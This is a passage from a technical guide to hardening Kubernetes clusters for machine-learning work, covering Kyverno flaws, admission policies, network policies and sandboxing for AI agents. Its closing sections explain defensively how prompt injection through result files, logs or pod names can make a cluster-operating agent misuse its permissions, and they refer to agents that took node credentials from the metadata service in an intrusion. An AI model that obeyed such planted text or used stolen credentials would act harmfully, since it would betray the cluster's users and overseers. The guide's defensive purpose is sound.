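Kyverno's newer CEL policies later turned out to have a similar flaw. A function that creates objects accepted a target namespace without checking that it matched the policy's own. Sharma (2026), in *Critical Kyverno Vulnerability*, notes that a user could have created a RoleBinding granting themselves administrator rights. The flaw had a severity score of 9.6 and affected only versions 1.18.0 and 1.18.1. The clusters at risk were therefore those that had upgraded in the eleven weeks between the release of version 1.18 and Kyverno's fix on 10 July 2026.

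Kyverno published its advisory three days later with a working demonstration of the attack, according to vuln.today. The National Vulnerability Database did not list the flaw until 26 August, so scanners that relied on it had no record to match during the six weeks when attackers could already copy the demonstration. Administrators should subscribe to the policy engine's own advisories.

Kyverno policies can send requests to web services. From version 1.16.0, the CEL functions for these requests had no restrictions (GCVE, 2026). GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Kyverno/Kyverno package* reports that someone who could write policies in one namespace could therefore use Kyverno's network access to reach other teams' services or the cloud metadata service. Kyverno introduced stronger controls on these requests in version 1.18.

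A related flaw, which scored 9.1, caused Kyverno to attach its service account token to requests that a `ClusterPolicy` sent to outside servers. Ordinary users cannot normally write a `ClusterPolicy`, but some policies build the server address from fields in a user's object. Intruder notes that the account can change webhook configurations, so someone who stole the token could disable Kyverno's checks. Versions 1.16.4, 1.17.2 and 1.18.0 include the fix.

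Another flaw let anyone who could create a policy of the older type crash Kyverno's background controller repeatedly until someone deleted the policy. The flaw also made the admission controller drop connections, which blocked every request that the policy matched. A team that could write cluster-wide policies could therefore stop other teams' work.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-46342* (2025) describes an April 2025 flaw with the opposite effect, in which an unreported internal error could make Kyverno skip rules that select namespaces by label. The request then succeeded as if it had passed the check. Neither extra copies of the engine nor the `Fail` setting would have helped, because the webhook responded normally.

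Administrators can limit the harm from the next such flaw by restricting who can write namespaced policies. Sharma recommends treating permission to create a `NamespacedMutatingPolicy` as close to cluster administrator, and the other namespaced types deserve the same caution. Kyverno's default roles extend Kubernetes' `admin` role so that namespace administrators can write policies, so many people may have this permission without having asked for it. If the platform team revokes it, other teams have to submit their rules for review, which is slower, but few research groups write their own admission rules.

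Reducing the engine's own permissions also helps, because it limits what a policy author can do through the engine. An engine that only validates pods does not need to read Secrets or create role bindings. One that copies Secrets into new namespaces does need access to Secrets, so it may be worth giving that task to a separate program.

Gatekeeper leaves less opportunity for abuse through namespaced policies, because its constraint templates and constraints are cluster-scoped and administrators normally write them. Its pods still need the same protection, especially if an administrator has configured it to cache other objects for rules to consult. The number of published advisories is a poor basis for choosing between the two engines, because it depends partly on how closely researchers have examined each one.

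### Rules inside the API server

Built-in CEL policies avoid many of these problems because they have no certificate to expire and no service account or pod of their own for an attacker to compromise. Kubernetes recommends them over webhooks wherever they can express the rule.

Ordinary built-in policies are still objects in the cluster's database. According to the Kubernetes project, they don't exist until someone creates them, which leaves a gap when a cluster first starts, and anyone with the right permissions can delete them. Another ordinary rule cannot prevent the deletion, because the API server does not apply such rules to admission policies, webhook configurations or their bindings, to avoid circular dependencies.

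Rules loaded from files on the API server's disk solve both problems. The files can contain webhook configurations as well as policies. This feature was in alpha in version 1.36. According to the Kubernetes project, the 1.37 beta is on by default but has no effect until an administrator specifies a directory of files. The API server loads the files before it accepts requests, and nobody can see, change or delete the resulting rules through the API.

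Rules from files can also protect the ordinary ones. This policy, adapted from an example in Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control*, refuses changes to built-in validating policies and bindings that carry a chosen label:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: protect-policies.static.k8s.io
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
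    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["admissionregistration.k8s.io"]
      apiVersions: ["*"]
      resources:
      - validatingadmissionpolicies
      - validatingadmissionpolicybindings
      operations: ["UPDATE", "DELETE"]
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      oldObject.metadata.?labels[?"example.org/protected"]
      .orValue("") != "true"
    message: "Ask the platform team to change this policy."
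---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: protect-policies-binding.static.k8s.io
spec:
  policyName: protect-policies.static.k8s.io
  validationActions: ["Deny"]
```

The names of objects loaded from files must end in `.static.k8s.io`, which the API server reserves for them. The condition checks the old version of the object, so nobody can remove the label and then delete the policy. Even a member of `system:masters` would need access to the API server's machine to get around the rule.

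The policy leaves out webhook configurations because Kyverno updates its own when its policies change, and the rule would block those updates. An exception for Kyverno's service account would allow them, but an attacker who stole Kyverno's token could still disable its webhook.

Policies defined in files cannot read settings from other objects, so a list of approved accounts has to be in the file itself. Webhooks defined in files need a fixed URL, because the cluster's internal services may not be available at startup. The API server won't start if a file is invalid. If a file becomes invalid while the server is running, the server keeps the previous rules and records the failure in a metric.

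Large clusters usually run several API servers, and each one reads only its own files. If the files differ, the same request may succeed on one server and fail on another. Each server publishes a hash of its files as a metric, so an administrator can compare the hashes. Users cannot look up these rules through the API, which makes a rule harder to understand when they run into it.

The provider of a managed Kubernetes service runs the API server, so customers can load admission policies from files only if the provider offers a way to do so. Otherwise, they have to rely on ordinary built-in policies, strict limits on who can change them, and an alert whenever someone does.

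Loading a CEL policy from a file doesn't let it check anything more, so many platforms will still need a policy engine. An administrator with access to the API server's disk can use files for the few rules that should never lapse, such as the ban on privileged pods outside system namespaces. Rules that vary between teams fit better in ordinary built-in policies, because those can read settings from other objects. The engine then handles only what CEL cannot express, so an outage or flaw in it exposes less of the cluster.

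## Restricting network traffic between workloads

Admission rules control which pods may start, but not which connections a running pod makes. A model server that meets the `restricted` standard can still connect to every other pod in the cluster unless a network policy prevents it.

### How network policies select pods and combine

A network policy applies only to pods in its own namespace. Its `podSelector` selects pods by label, and an empty selector selects every pod in the namespace. The policy lists the incoming (`Ingress`) connections it allows, the outgoing (`Egress`) ones, or both. A rule can identify the other end of a connection by pod labels, namespace labels or a range of IP addresses, and it can limit the ports.

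Once a network policy selects a pod for incoming or outgoing traffic, only connections that some policy allows get through in that direction. One pod can connect to another only if the source allows the outgoing connection and the destination allows the incoming one. Replies to allowed connections need no separate rule. A pod's own node can always connect to it, so Kubernetes' health checks keep working.

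Namespace network policies have no order and cannot explicitly deny traffic. If one policy allows all incoming traffic to a pod, no other namespace policy can take that permission away. Kubernetes' `edit` role includes permission to write these policies, so anyone with that role in the `vision` namespace can reopen it to all incoming traffic. They cannot do the same to `speech` from there, because the pods in `speech` have their own rules for incoming traffic.

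A single hyphen can change what a rule means. This one admits only gateway pods in the `inference` namespace:

```yaml
# Part of a network policy
ingress:
- from:
  - namespaceSelector:
      matchLabels:
        kubernetes.io/metadata.name: inference
    podSelector:
      matchLabels:
        app: gateway
```

A hyphen before `podSelector` would make the two conditions alternatives, so the rule would admit every pod in `inference` and any pod labelled `app: gateway` in the policy's own namespace. The Kubernetes documentation recommends `kubectl describe` for checking how the cluster has interpreted a policy.

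Whoever creates a pod chooses its labels, so anyone who can create pods in `inference` can create one that this rule admits. They cannot choose the namespace's name label, because the API server sets it.

Network policies cover TCP, UDP and SCTP, which carry nearly all application traffic. How they treat other protocols, such as ICMP (used by `ping`), depends on the network plugin. As of Kubernetes 1.33, network policies could not refer to a service by name, inspect encrypted connections or log the traffic they blocked.

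### Why a policy may do nothing

The API server stores a network policy without reporting an error even if the cluster's network plugin, the software that connects pods to one another, cannot enforce it. According to Virtuozzo's *Using network policies in Kubernetes*, clusters on the company's platform up to version 1.29 used Flannel by default, which does not support network policies. Clusters created with version 1.30 or later use Cilium, which does. An administrator of an older cluster that uses Flannel could therefore define a full set of policies without restricting any traffic.

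The simplest check is to deny all traffic in a test namespace and confirm that a connection which worked before now fails.

Even a plugin that enforces policies needs a moment to process a new one, and a pod that starts before then may run unprotected for a while. It is best to create the policies together with the namespace, before any workloads arrive. Plugins also differ in whether a new policy closes connections that are already open, so an administrator who adds a policy during an intrusion should not assume that it has disconnected the intruder.

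### Closing a namespace step by step

The safest order is to map the traffic the workloads need, deny all traffic in both directions, allow DNS lookups, and then allow each mapped flow. If the namespace is already in use, testing the rules on a copy first is worthwhile because the denial also affects running jobs.

These two policies deny all traffic in `vision` and then allow name lookup:

```yaml
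apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: default-deny-all
  namespace: vision
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: ["Ingress", "Egress"]
---
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: allow-dns
  namespace: vision
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: ["Egress"]
  egress:
  - to:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          k8s-app: kube-dns   # the cluster's DNS pods
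      namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system
    ports:   # DNS uses both protocols
    - port: 53
      protocol: TCP
    - port: 53
      protocol: UDP
```

Without `allow-dns`, almost every program in the namespace would fail, because programs find services by name. The rule needs a different destination on OpenShift and on clusters that run a DNS cache on each node. A workload can still send a little data out of the cluster in DNS queries, because the DNS service normally forwards queries for outside names.

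Mapping takes the most work. An application's configuration usually lists its ports, but Kubernetes treats the list as documentation and does not check it. In *Inside Job*, Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2025) installed 287 open-source applications from six organisations, each on an empty cluster, and compared the ports each one opened with its configuration. They found 634 misconfigurations, and 90% of the applications had at least one.

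| Misconfiguration | Cases |
|---|---|
| No active network policy | 241 |
| A port is open but not declared | 188 |
| A port is declared but not open | 67 |
| Unrelated components share labels | 57 |
| The program picks a new port at each start | 35 |
| Services refer to wrong or missing ports | 35 |
| The pod uses the node's own network | 11 |

Network policies based on the declared ports would block some traffic that the applications need and might allow ports that nothing legitimate uses. When two components share a label, a policy that uses it to select one also selects the other. The developers who responded to the researchers considered these label collisions the most serious type of problem, and ports that were declared but not open the least serious.

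The total of 634 therefore mixes serious problems with minor ones, and the researchers did not measure how many an attacker could exploit. None of the six organisations specialises in machine learning. The most useful result is that 84% of the applications had no active network policy. Nearly all of those came from organisations that package software for others. Of the 46 applications that Wikimedia and the European Environment Agency maintain for their own use, only two had no active policy.

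Some of the packagers argued that network policies are too specific to each user to include. Bufalino and colleagues call this view unsafe and fundamentally incorrect. Bufalino also said in a KubeFM interview, *Safer Kubernetes Networking and AI Boundaries* (2026), that it is very hard to write policies for an application without knowing how it works. That is a good reason for the packager to write the rules for traffic between an application's own components, but only the cluster's administrator knows which outside workloads should be able to call it.

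Installing a packaged policy is not always enough. The researchers enabled every policy they could find and concluded that most misconfigurations remained, although only 18 of the 101 applications with policies enabled still had a misconfigured port that other pods could reach. Some of the policies were strict but applied to pods on the node's network, where they had no effect.

Recording real traffic gives a better map of the connections between workloads than configuration files do. The recording should cover a full training job, a model update and a restart, since some connections occur only during these events. It may also include an intruder's traffic or connections that nobody needs, so the administrator should establish why each connection is needed before allowing it.

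### An example with 200 pods

Suppose a cluster has five namespaces with 40 pods each, not counting the system's own pods. Without network policies, a compromised pod in the `vision` namespace can connect to all 199 others.

The administrator now isolates the namespaces, so that pods accept connections only from pods in the same namespace. The compromised pod can then reach 39 others. Every team also needs the model store, which consists of three pods in the `platform` namespace, so the administrator adds rules that allow this traffic at both the teams' pods and the store's pods. The compromised pod can now reach 42 others.

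| | Pods that one pod in `vision` can reach | Possible connections in the whole cluster |
|---|---|---|
| No policies | 199 | 39,800 |
| Isolation by namespace | 39 | 7,800 |
| The same, plus the shared model store | 42 | 8,280 |
| A model server that may open connections only to the store | 3 | Depends on the other pods' rules |

Two or three policies per namespace remove 79% of the possible connections, leaving 42. Reducing that to 3 requires rules for individual workloads, which take longer to write and break more often. These rules make the most sense for pods that handle outside input, such as model servers.

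The shared store now matters more than any other service, because an intruder who compromised it from `vision` could then reach the other 37 pods in `platform`, though not `speech`, which accepts no connections from `platform`. The store should have its own egress rules that allow only the connections it needs.

### When an open network exposes a service

Many services have weak access checks, or none, because their developers expected only certain programs to connect, but on an open pod network any pod can connect to them.

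OpenShift AI's operator for Llama Stack, a server for building applications on language models, created services without any network policy. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-12805*, a user in one namespace could send requests directly to another user's Llama Stack instance and possibly view or change sensitive data. NVD lists version 2.25 as affected, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12805* (2026) lists a severity score of 8.1. Red Hat issued advisories for the corrected version, 2.25.2, on 5 and 12 February 2026, according to Vulners' *CVE-2025-12805*, and the CVE entry followed on 26 March.

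The attacker needed no special permission and no bug in the request-handling code. A team whose namespace denied incoming traffic by default would have been safe from users in other namespaces. Other pods in the same namespace could still have connected if the team's rules allowed it.

The 2025 Kubeflow audit by Korczynski and Korczynski found a similar assumption in Katib's web interface and the Notebooks backend, which both read the user's name from the `kubeflow-userid` header without verifying it. In Kubeflow's usual setup, users sign in at a shared gateway, and trusting the header is safe as long as every request comes through that gateway. But a pod that can connect to either service directly can put any name in the header.

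A network policy that admits only the gateway makes the assumption true again. The auditors recommend a more thorough fix, in which the service verifies a secret, such as a token, and derives the user's name from it. This would still protect the service if somebody deleted the policy or compromised another pod that the policy admits.

The same audit listed 19 components without a network policy in a standard Kubeflow installation and rated the finding moderate. A policy would probably do nothing for two of them, the API server and the test cluster's network plugin, because both run on the node's network. The auditors may have installed a third, a security scanner, themselves. The most important are the programs that handle logins, the Istio gateways and six components of Knative, which KServe can use to run models. These last components all came with Kubeflow but belong to other projects,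 so an administrator who reviews only Kubeflow's own components would miss them.

Katib and Notebooks are not on the list, which suggests that some policy already selected them. The audit does not show whether that policy allowed traffic only from the gateway, so an administrator should read the policy.

Bufalino and colleagues also examined Concourse, a system that builds and tests software. Its central pod controls the workers through ports that only programs in that pod should use, but the ports were open to the whole cluster. From an ordinary pod, the researchers could start containers on the workers and edit running jobs. Ray also has a head pod that directs workers, so its ports are worth checking too. Any service that is safe only if unknown pods never send it requests needs a network policy.

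### Traffic that machine-learning workloads need

**Training workers.** The workers of a distributed job exchange data constantly, often on ports that change at each start. It is more practical to allow every port between workers than to list them:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: training-workers
  namespace: vision
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
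      workload: training
  policyTypes: ["Ingress", "Egress"]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          workload: training
  egress:
  - to:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          workload: training
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: platform
      podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          app: model-store
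    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 8443
```

The port is the one the model store's pods listen on, which can differ from the port of the service in front of them. The store needs a matching rule for incoming traffic.

A network policy can't express "workers of the same job", so two jobs in `vision` with this label can reach each other. To separate them, each job needs its own label and policy, which a policy engine can generate. This is worth doing if the jobs use data with different access rules.

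Many jobs download models and datasets from the internet. A standard Kubernetes NetworkPolicy can allow external destinations only by IP address range, and a large website's addresses change often. Teams can instead download through a mirror or proxy inside the cluster. The training pods then need access to that one service, and only it needs internet access.

**Inference gateways.** A model server should normally accept queries only from the gateway that checks and distributes them. CERN, the particle physics laboratory, uses this pattern for the web services of one of its experiments. *Implementation of New Security Features in CMSWEB Kubernetes Cluster at CERN* (2024) describes a test environment in which a back-end service accepts traffic only from three front-end services in another namespace. Model servers usually also need a rule that lets the monitoring system collect their metrics.

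**Fast interconnects.** Network policies generally govern only the network interface that the cluster's main plugin manages. *The Kubernetes Network Driver Model* (2025) explains that the standard plugin interface was designed to be simple, and that developers added support for multiple network interfaces through workarounds. A second network interface for training traffic therefore often has no policy. With RDMA, the network card also moves data without going through the kernel, where many plugins filter packets. Administrators have to separate teams in the network equipment, for example with InfiniBand partitions or virtual networks, or let only one team at a time use a group of connected nodes.

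Kubernetes does not define how network policies apply to pods that use the node's own network (`hostNetwork: true`). Most network plugins can't tell such a pod's traffic from the node's and ignore the pod when they match labels. Since a pod must accept connections from its own node, a training worker on the node's network can then reach every pod on that machine, whatever those pods' policies allow. The `baseline` security level forbids `hostNetwork`, so the setting should occur only in namespaces with an explicit exception.

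### The metadata service and the API server

Neither of these is an ordinary pod, so a rule that selects pods by label usually cannot cover them.

The cloud metadata service, where the agents at Hugging Face got their node credentials, has the address 169.254.169.254 on the large clouds. The default-deny policy above blocks it, but a later rule that lets a pod use the internet can easily open it again. Such a rule needs exceptions:

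```yaml
# Part of a network policy
egress:
- to:
  - ipBlock:
      cidr: 0.0.0.0/0
      except:
      - 169.254.169.254/32
      - 10.0.0.0/8   # replace with the cluster's own ranges
  ports:
  - protocol: TCP
    port: 443
```

The exceptions narrow only this rule, so a pod can still reach the address if another policy for that pod allows it. Some clouds also offer the service at an IPv6 address, which needs its own exception on clusters that use IPv6.

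Pods that share the node's network may bypass the network policy, so the cloud provider's settings should also restrict access to the metadata service. On AWS, an administrator can require session tokens for the service and limit its replies to one network hop. The replies then reach the node but normally not pods that have their own network namespace.

Blocking the metadata address can also cut off pods that need it. On GKE, pods with their own limited cloud identity get that identity's credentials through the same address, from a substitute service that does not return the node's credentials. Administrators should check which kind of metadata service their pods reach before blocking the address.

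The API server usually runs outside the pod network, so a policy has to identify it by IP address, and on a managed cluster that address may change. Pods also normally contact it through an internal service address, which the cluster replaces with the real one. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the order in which address rules and this replacement apply is undefined, so a rule that works on one cluster may fail on another. Cilium avoids the problem with a built-in name for the API server.

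Controllers and notebooks that start jobs need to connect to the API server, but a plain model server doesn't. If the model server's outgoing rules don't allow traffic to the API server, an intruder in that pod can't use a stolen token from there.

The API server also connects to admission webhooks. If an administrator denies incoming traffic to the policy engine's namespace without allowing these connections, the effect can be the same as a webhook outage.

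### Rules above the namespace

If thirty teams write their own network policies, one of them will eventually make a mistake. Administrators can set limits for every namespace with a `ClusterNetworkPolicy`, a newer policy type that can deny traffic as well as allow it. According to Google Cloud's *Configure cluster network policies*, the cluster evaluates rules in the `Admin` tier first, then the namespaces' ordinary policies, then the `Baseline` tier. Within the two administrator tiers, the first matching rule applies. `Accept` and `Deny` end the evaluation, and `Pass` moves it to the next tier.

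A ban that no team should be able to lift belongs in `Admin`:

```yaml
apiVersion: policy.networking.k8s.io/v1alpha2
kind: ClusterNetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: block-metadata-service
spec:
  tier: Admin
  priority: 10
  subject:
    namespaces:
      matchExpressions:
      - key: kubernetes.io/metadata.name
        operator: NotIn
        values: ["kube-system"]
  egress:
  - name: block-metadata-service
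    action: Deny
    to:
    - networks:
      - 169.254.169.254/32
```

The policy leaves out `kube-system` because some system components need the metadata service. A general rule denying traffic between namespaces fits better in `Baseline`, since teams can then open the connections they need with ordinary policies.

The type is still new. Network Policy API's *API update for v1alpha2* (2025), from the Kubernetes group that develops the API, explains that the type replaces two earlier ones with nearly identical functions. Seetharaman (2026) announced the first release with the new type on 2 June, in *Network Policy API v0.2.0 released*, and hoped for a beta around KubeCon North America later in the year. When the release was announced, Calico and Kube-OVN already supported the type. GKE supports it from version 1.36.0-gke.4447000 on clusters that use Google's Dataplane V2, and Isovalent's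 *Cilium 1.20* describes Cilium as aligning with it.

Network Policy API's *Versioning* warns that developers may remove a type or change it incompatibly until it reaches beta. The June release already renamed one of the actions and cut the maximum number of rules from 100 to 25, though Google's documentation still lists 100. Administrators who adopt the type now should keep their policies short and test them at every upgrade. Those who prefer to wait can use their plugin's own cluster-wide policies, which work only with that plugin.

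Some cluster policies can allow outgoing traffic by domain name, which suits jobs that download models. In the common API, these rules are experimental and can only allow traffic, so they need a lower-priority rule that denies everything else. Plugins generally enforce them by watching DNS lookups and allowing traffic to the IP addresses they return. Because many websites share IP addresses, a rule may also allow traffic to sites it doesn't name. It also doesn't restrict what a pod sends to an allowed site.

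A service mesh such as Istio routes traffic through proxies that encrypt it and verify both ends with certificates. Rules can then admit traffic based on the sender's service account instead of its pod labels, and can restrict individual web requests. For Katib, an administrator could allow requests only from the gateway's service account, but an intruder who controls the gateway's pod would also have that identity.

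| | What identifies the other end | Can deny traffic explicitly? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network policy | Labels and addresses | No | Stable |
| `ClusterNetworkPolicy` | Labels and addresses | Yes | Alpha |
| Domain-name rules | The website's name | No | Experimental in the common API |
| Cilium's own policies | An identity based on the pod's labels, and optionally the content of web requests | Yes | Established, but only with Cilium |
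| Istio | Certificates tied to service accounts | Yes | Established; some newer features in beta |

*Cilium and VDM* (2024) describes the label-based identities in the fourth row, which stay the same when a pod's address changes. CNCF's *Istio Brings Future Ready Service Mesh to the AI Era* (2026) lists two Istio features that reached beta in March. One lets the version of Istio that doesn't need a proxy in every pod work across several clusters, and the other routes queries to models.

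A service mesh does not replace network policies. Bufalino and colleagues note that pods can still bypass the mesh by connecting to one another directly, unless a network policy stops them. *Enabling Network Policy Enforcement in Service Meshes* (Farkiani, Liu and Crowley, 2025) adds that mesh rules take a lot of work to maintain. It also cites an estimate from earlier work that only 9% of clusters use network policies, but that figure is a poor guide to clusters in 2026.

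Farkiani and colleagues built a prototype that enforces address-level rules inside the mesh, so the rules don't depend on the cluster's plugin. Direct requests between two test services took 1.8 milliseconds on average, compared with 1.2 for an ordinary setup with Istio and network policies. The test used three small web servers on a single node, so it gives little idea of how much the prototype would slow a training job. The prototype also gives pods the `NET_ADMIN` capability, which the `baseline` level forbids. For now, administrators who run Istio still need a plugin that enforces network policies, and they have to maintain both sets of rules.

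## Running AI agents and the code they write

Many AI agents only run on the cluster. A researcher gives one a task, such as analysing a dataset, and it writes and runs code in a pod. Other agents operate the cluster, using credentials for the API server to find out why a job failed and sometimes to fix it.

An agent of the first kind is another pod running unreviewed code, so the administrator mainly has to limit what that code can reach. An agent of the second kind also has permissions on the cluster and acts on text that other people wrote, so it is likely to become a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its permissions.

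### Choosing an isolation runtime

According to Superuser, the OpenInfra Foundation's online magazine, the main weakness of ordinary containers for running agents is that they share a kernel with their node. The foundation has an interest in this argument because it hosts Kata Containers, one of the alternatives, but the Kubernetes project gives similar advice about untrusted code.

gVisor runs a second kernel as an ordinary program between the container and the node. This second kernel handles most of the container's system calls (the requests that programs make to a kernel), so a flaw in the node's kernel is harder to reach. Kata Containers runs each pod in a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel. Once an administrator has installed either one, users can select it for a pod by setting a runtime class in the pod's specification.

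| | What separates the code from other workloads | Start-up | Main cost | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Limits that the shared kernel enforces | About a second | None extra | Full support |
| gVisor | A second kernel in user space | Close to an ordinary container | Slower file and network operations | Certain NVIDIA models and driver versions |
| Kata Containers | A virtual machine | Somewhat longer, because the machine has to boot | Memory for each extra kernel, and nodes that support virtualisation | Usually a whole GPU per virtual machine, with extra setup |
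| Separate nodes | Different machines, but the same API server | Minutes if a new node has to start | Idle capacity | Full support |
| Separate cluster | Different machines and a different API server | Minutes if a new node has to start | Idle capacity and a second cluster to maintain | Full support |

The figure of one second comes from Kubernetes (2026), which considers even that too slow for an agent that somebody is talking to.

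Most agents don't need GPU support in their own pods because they call a model over the network. If an agent does need a GPU, gVisor passes its GPU requests on to the node's driver, so a flaw in the driver may still be exploitable.

gVisor is a reasonable default for short tasks such as data analysis. Kata Containers suits programs that need system calls gVisor lacks, and agents whose users don't trust one another. Agents that test security tools belong in a separate cluster, because they are supposed to look for ways out. None of these options limits what an agent can do with a credential it finds, which matters because the agents in the July 2026 intrusion advanced mostly by using credentials.

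### The Agent Sandbox project

An agent often needs one long-lived pod with its own files, and it may be idle for hours between tasks. Kubernetes' built-in types can provide this, but only with several objects per agent. Google introduced Agent Sandbox to replace them with one. The project belongs to SIG Apps, the Kubernetes group responsible for application workloads, and adds four custom resources:

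| Type | What it does | Who should be able to write it |
|---|---|---|
| `Sandbox` | Describes one pod with a stable name and optional storage | The platform team and the project's controller |
| `SandboxTemplate` | Holds settings for many similar sandboxes | The platform team |
| `SandboxWarmPool` | Keeps some sandboxes running in advance | The platform team |
| `SandboxClaim` | Requests a sandbox from a pool | Users, or a program acting for them |

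A pool of waiting pods can assign a sandbox in milliseconds, according to Kubernetes' *Documentation* for the project, but the pods use memory and processor time even when nobody needs them.

The last column of the table is a recommendation. A `Sandbox` accepts a complete pod specification, and the controller creates the pod, so permission to write a `Sandbox` is about as powerful as permission to create pods. A `SandboxClaim` exposes much less.

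The Agent Sandbox project leaves isolation to gVisor, Kata Containers or another runtime. If nobody names a runtime class, the "sandbox" is an ordinary container on most clusters. Kubernetes provides an example of a built-in admission policy that refuses any `Sandbox` without gVisor. Applying the same condition to pods also covers agents that somebody starts another way:

```yaml
# Part of a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy for pods
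# in the namespaces where agents run
validations:
- expression: >-
    object.spec.?runtimeClassName.orValue("") == "gvisor"
  message: "Agent pods must use gVisor."
```

Sandboxes created from a template have safer defaults than ordinary pods. According to Kubernetes' *Runtime API* reference, they get no service account token unless the template specifies one. Claims cannot add environment variables or storage, and they can add labels only under approved prefixes, which makes it hard for a user to copy a label that a network policy uses to grant access.

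By default, a sandbox accepts connections only from the project's own router and can open connections only to the public internet. These rules protect the metadata service and other teams' pods, but they also block access to a model server inside the cluster and let the agent send data to any website. An agent that works with internal data needs rules that let it reach the model server but not arbitrary websites.

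By default, a warm pool keeps its waiting sandboxes when the template changes, so an agent can receive one with the old settings after a security fix. Setting the update strategy to `Recreate` replaces the waiting sandboxes at once, but not those already in use. Changes to network rules, however, reach every sandbox made from the template because they all share one policy. Sandboxes never expire unless someone sets an expiry time, and a suspended sandbox keeps its storage, so a malicious file would still be there when the agent resumes.

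Agent Sandbox is changing quickly. Kuo (2026), in *[ANNOUNCE] Agent Sandbox updates*, reported version 0.4.3 on 1 May, and the installation guide now uses 1.0.2. In the March announcement, a claim referred to a template, but the current reference requires it to name a warm pool. Administrators should check examples against their installed version.

Isolation also doesn't establish who is using an agent. An example from the Kubernetes project, written for Microsoft's cloud, gives each user an agent in its own virtual machine. A proxy chooses the machine from a name in a request header. Anyone who copies this design has to verify first that the name belongs to the caller, or a caller could reach a colleague's agent by changing the header.

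### An example: one data store and one model

Suppose Ines's team wants an agent that reads experiment results, writes code to analyse them and saves a report. The agent needs a data store in the `platform` namespace and a model behind the gateway in `inference`. Researchers send it tasks through a web front end that the platform team runs.

Kubernetes' *Warm Pool Quickstart* includes a hardened template that uses gVisor and allows only DNS lookups out of the sandbox. The template below starts from the same idea and adds the two destinations:

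```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: ServiceAccount
metadata:
  name: results-agent   # no roles or bindings
  namespace: vision-agents
automountServiceAccountToken: false
---
apiVersion: extensions.agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: SandboxTemplate
metadata:
  name: results-agent
  namespace: vision-agents
spec:
  podTemplate:
    spec:
      runtimeClassName: gvisor
      serviceAccountName: results-agent
      automountServiceAccountToken: false
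      securityContext:
        runAsNonRoot: true
        runAsUser: 1000
        seccompProfile:
          type: RuntimeDefault
      containers:
      - name: agent
        image: registry.example.org/results-agent:1.0
        securityContext:
          allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
          readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
          capabilities:
            drop: ["ALL"]
        resources:
          limits:
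            cpu: "2"
            memory: 4Gi
        volumeMounts:
        - name: tokens
          mountPath: /var/run/secrets/agent
          readOnly: true
        - name: scratch
          mountPath: /tmp
      volumes:
      - name: tokens
        projected:
          sources:
          - serviceAccountToken:
              path: store
              audience: results-store
              expirationSeconds: 900
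          - serviceAccountToken:
              path: model
              audience: model-gateway
              expirationSeconds: 900
      - name: scratch
        emptyDir:
          sizeLimit: 5Gi
  networkPolicy:
    ingress:
    - from:
      - namespaceSelector:
          matchLabels:
            kubernetes.io/metadata.name: platform
        podSelector:
          matchLabels:
            app: agent-frontend
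      ports:
      - protocol: TCP
        port: 8080
    egress:
    - to:   # name lookup
      - podSelector:
          matchLabels:
            k8s-app: kube-dns   # the cluster's DNS pods
        namespaceSelector:
          matchLabels:
            kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system
      ports:   # DNS uses both protocols
      - port: 53
        protocol: TCP
      - port: 53
        protocol: UDP
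    - to:   # the data store
      - namespaceSelector:
          matchLabels:
            kubernetes.io/metadata.name: platform
        podSelector:
          matchLabels:
            app: results-store
      ports:
      - protocol: TCP
        port: 8443
    - to:   # the model
      - namespaceSelector:
          matchLabels:
            kubernetes.io/metadata.name: inference
        podSelector:
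          matchLabels:
            app: gateway
      ports:
      - protocol: TCP
        port: 8443
```

**Identity.** The agent's service account has no permissions on the cluster. The store and the gateway use it to recognise the agent. The agent has a separate 15-minute token for each, and the API server accepts neither token. The store should let this account read the team's results and write to one folder for reports. All the sandboxes share the account, but each token includes the pod's name, so the store can log which sandbox made a request.

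The pod settings meet the `restricted` Pod Security Standard. The agent can write only to its temporary volume, so the image has to include the packages the agent needs.

The network rules replace the project's defaults, so the agent has no internet access. The store and the gateway need matching rules for incoming traffic if their namespaces deny it by default.

The front end creates a `SandboxClaim` with a shutdown time for each task. Outside the platform team, only the front end's account needs to create claims in this namespace.

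Suppose a result file contains hostile instructions and the agent follows them. The code it writes can read every result the account can read, and it can save a false report. It can't delete results, call the API server or upload data to a website, although it could leak a little data through DNS queries. If the team's projects have different access rules, each project needs its own account and template. Otherwise, hostile instructions in one project's file could direct the agent to another project's data.

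The generated code can also read both tokens, since it runs in the agent's container. A stricter design runs the code in a second sandbox with no tokens or network access, and the agent passes data in and gets results back. This takes more work to build and debug.

### Why text is a risk to agents that operate clusters

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. Someone who can write part of that material can therefore try to add their own instructions, an attack known as *prompt injection*.

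Many people on a cluster can write text that an AI agent may read. In KubeFM's *Securing AI agents in Kubernetes*, an October 2026 interview, Andrew Martin, founder of the security consultancy Control Plane, points out that logs, alerts and even pod names can now influence what happens to the system. Any user who can run a pod can write to its log. If an agent with access to thirty namespaces reads that log, the user can pass messages to a program with far more permissions than their own.

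Agents usually reach the API server through a *tool server*, a program that offers them actions such as listing pods or deleting a job. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The tool server often has its own credentials and uses them for every caller, so it can be a confused deputy as well.

### Published flaws in tool servers and agent platforms

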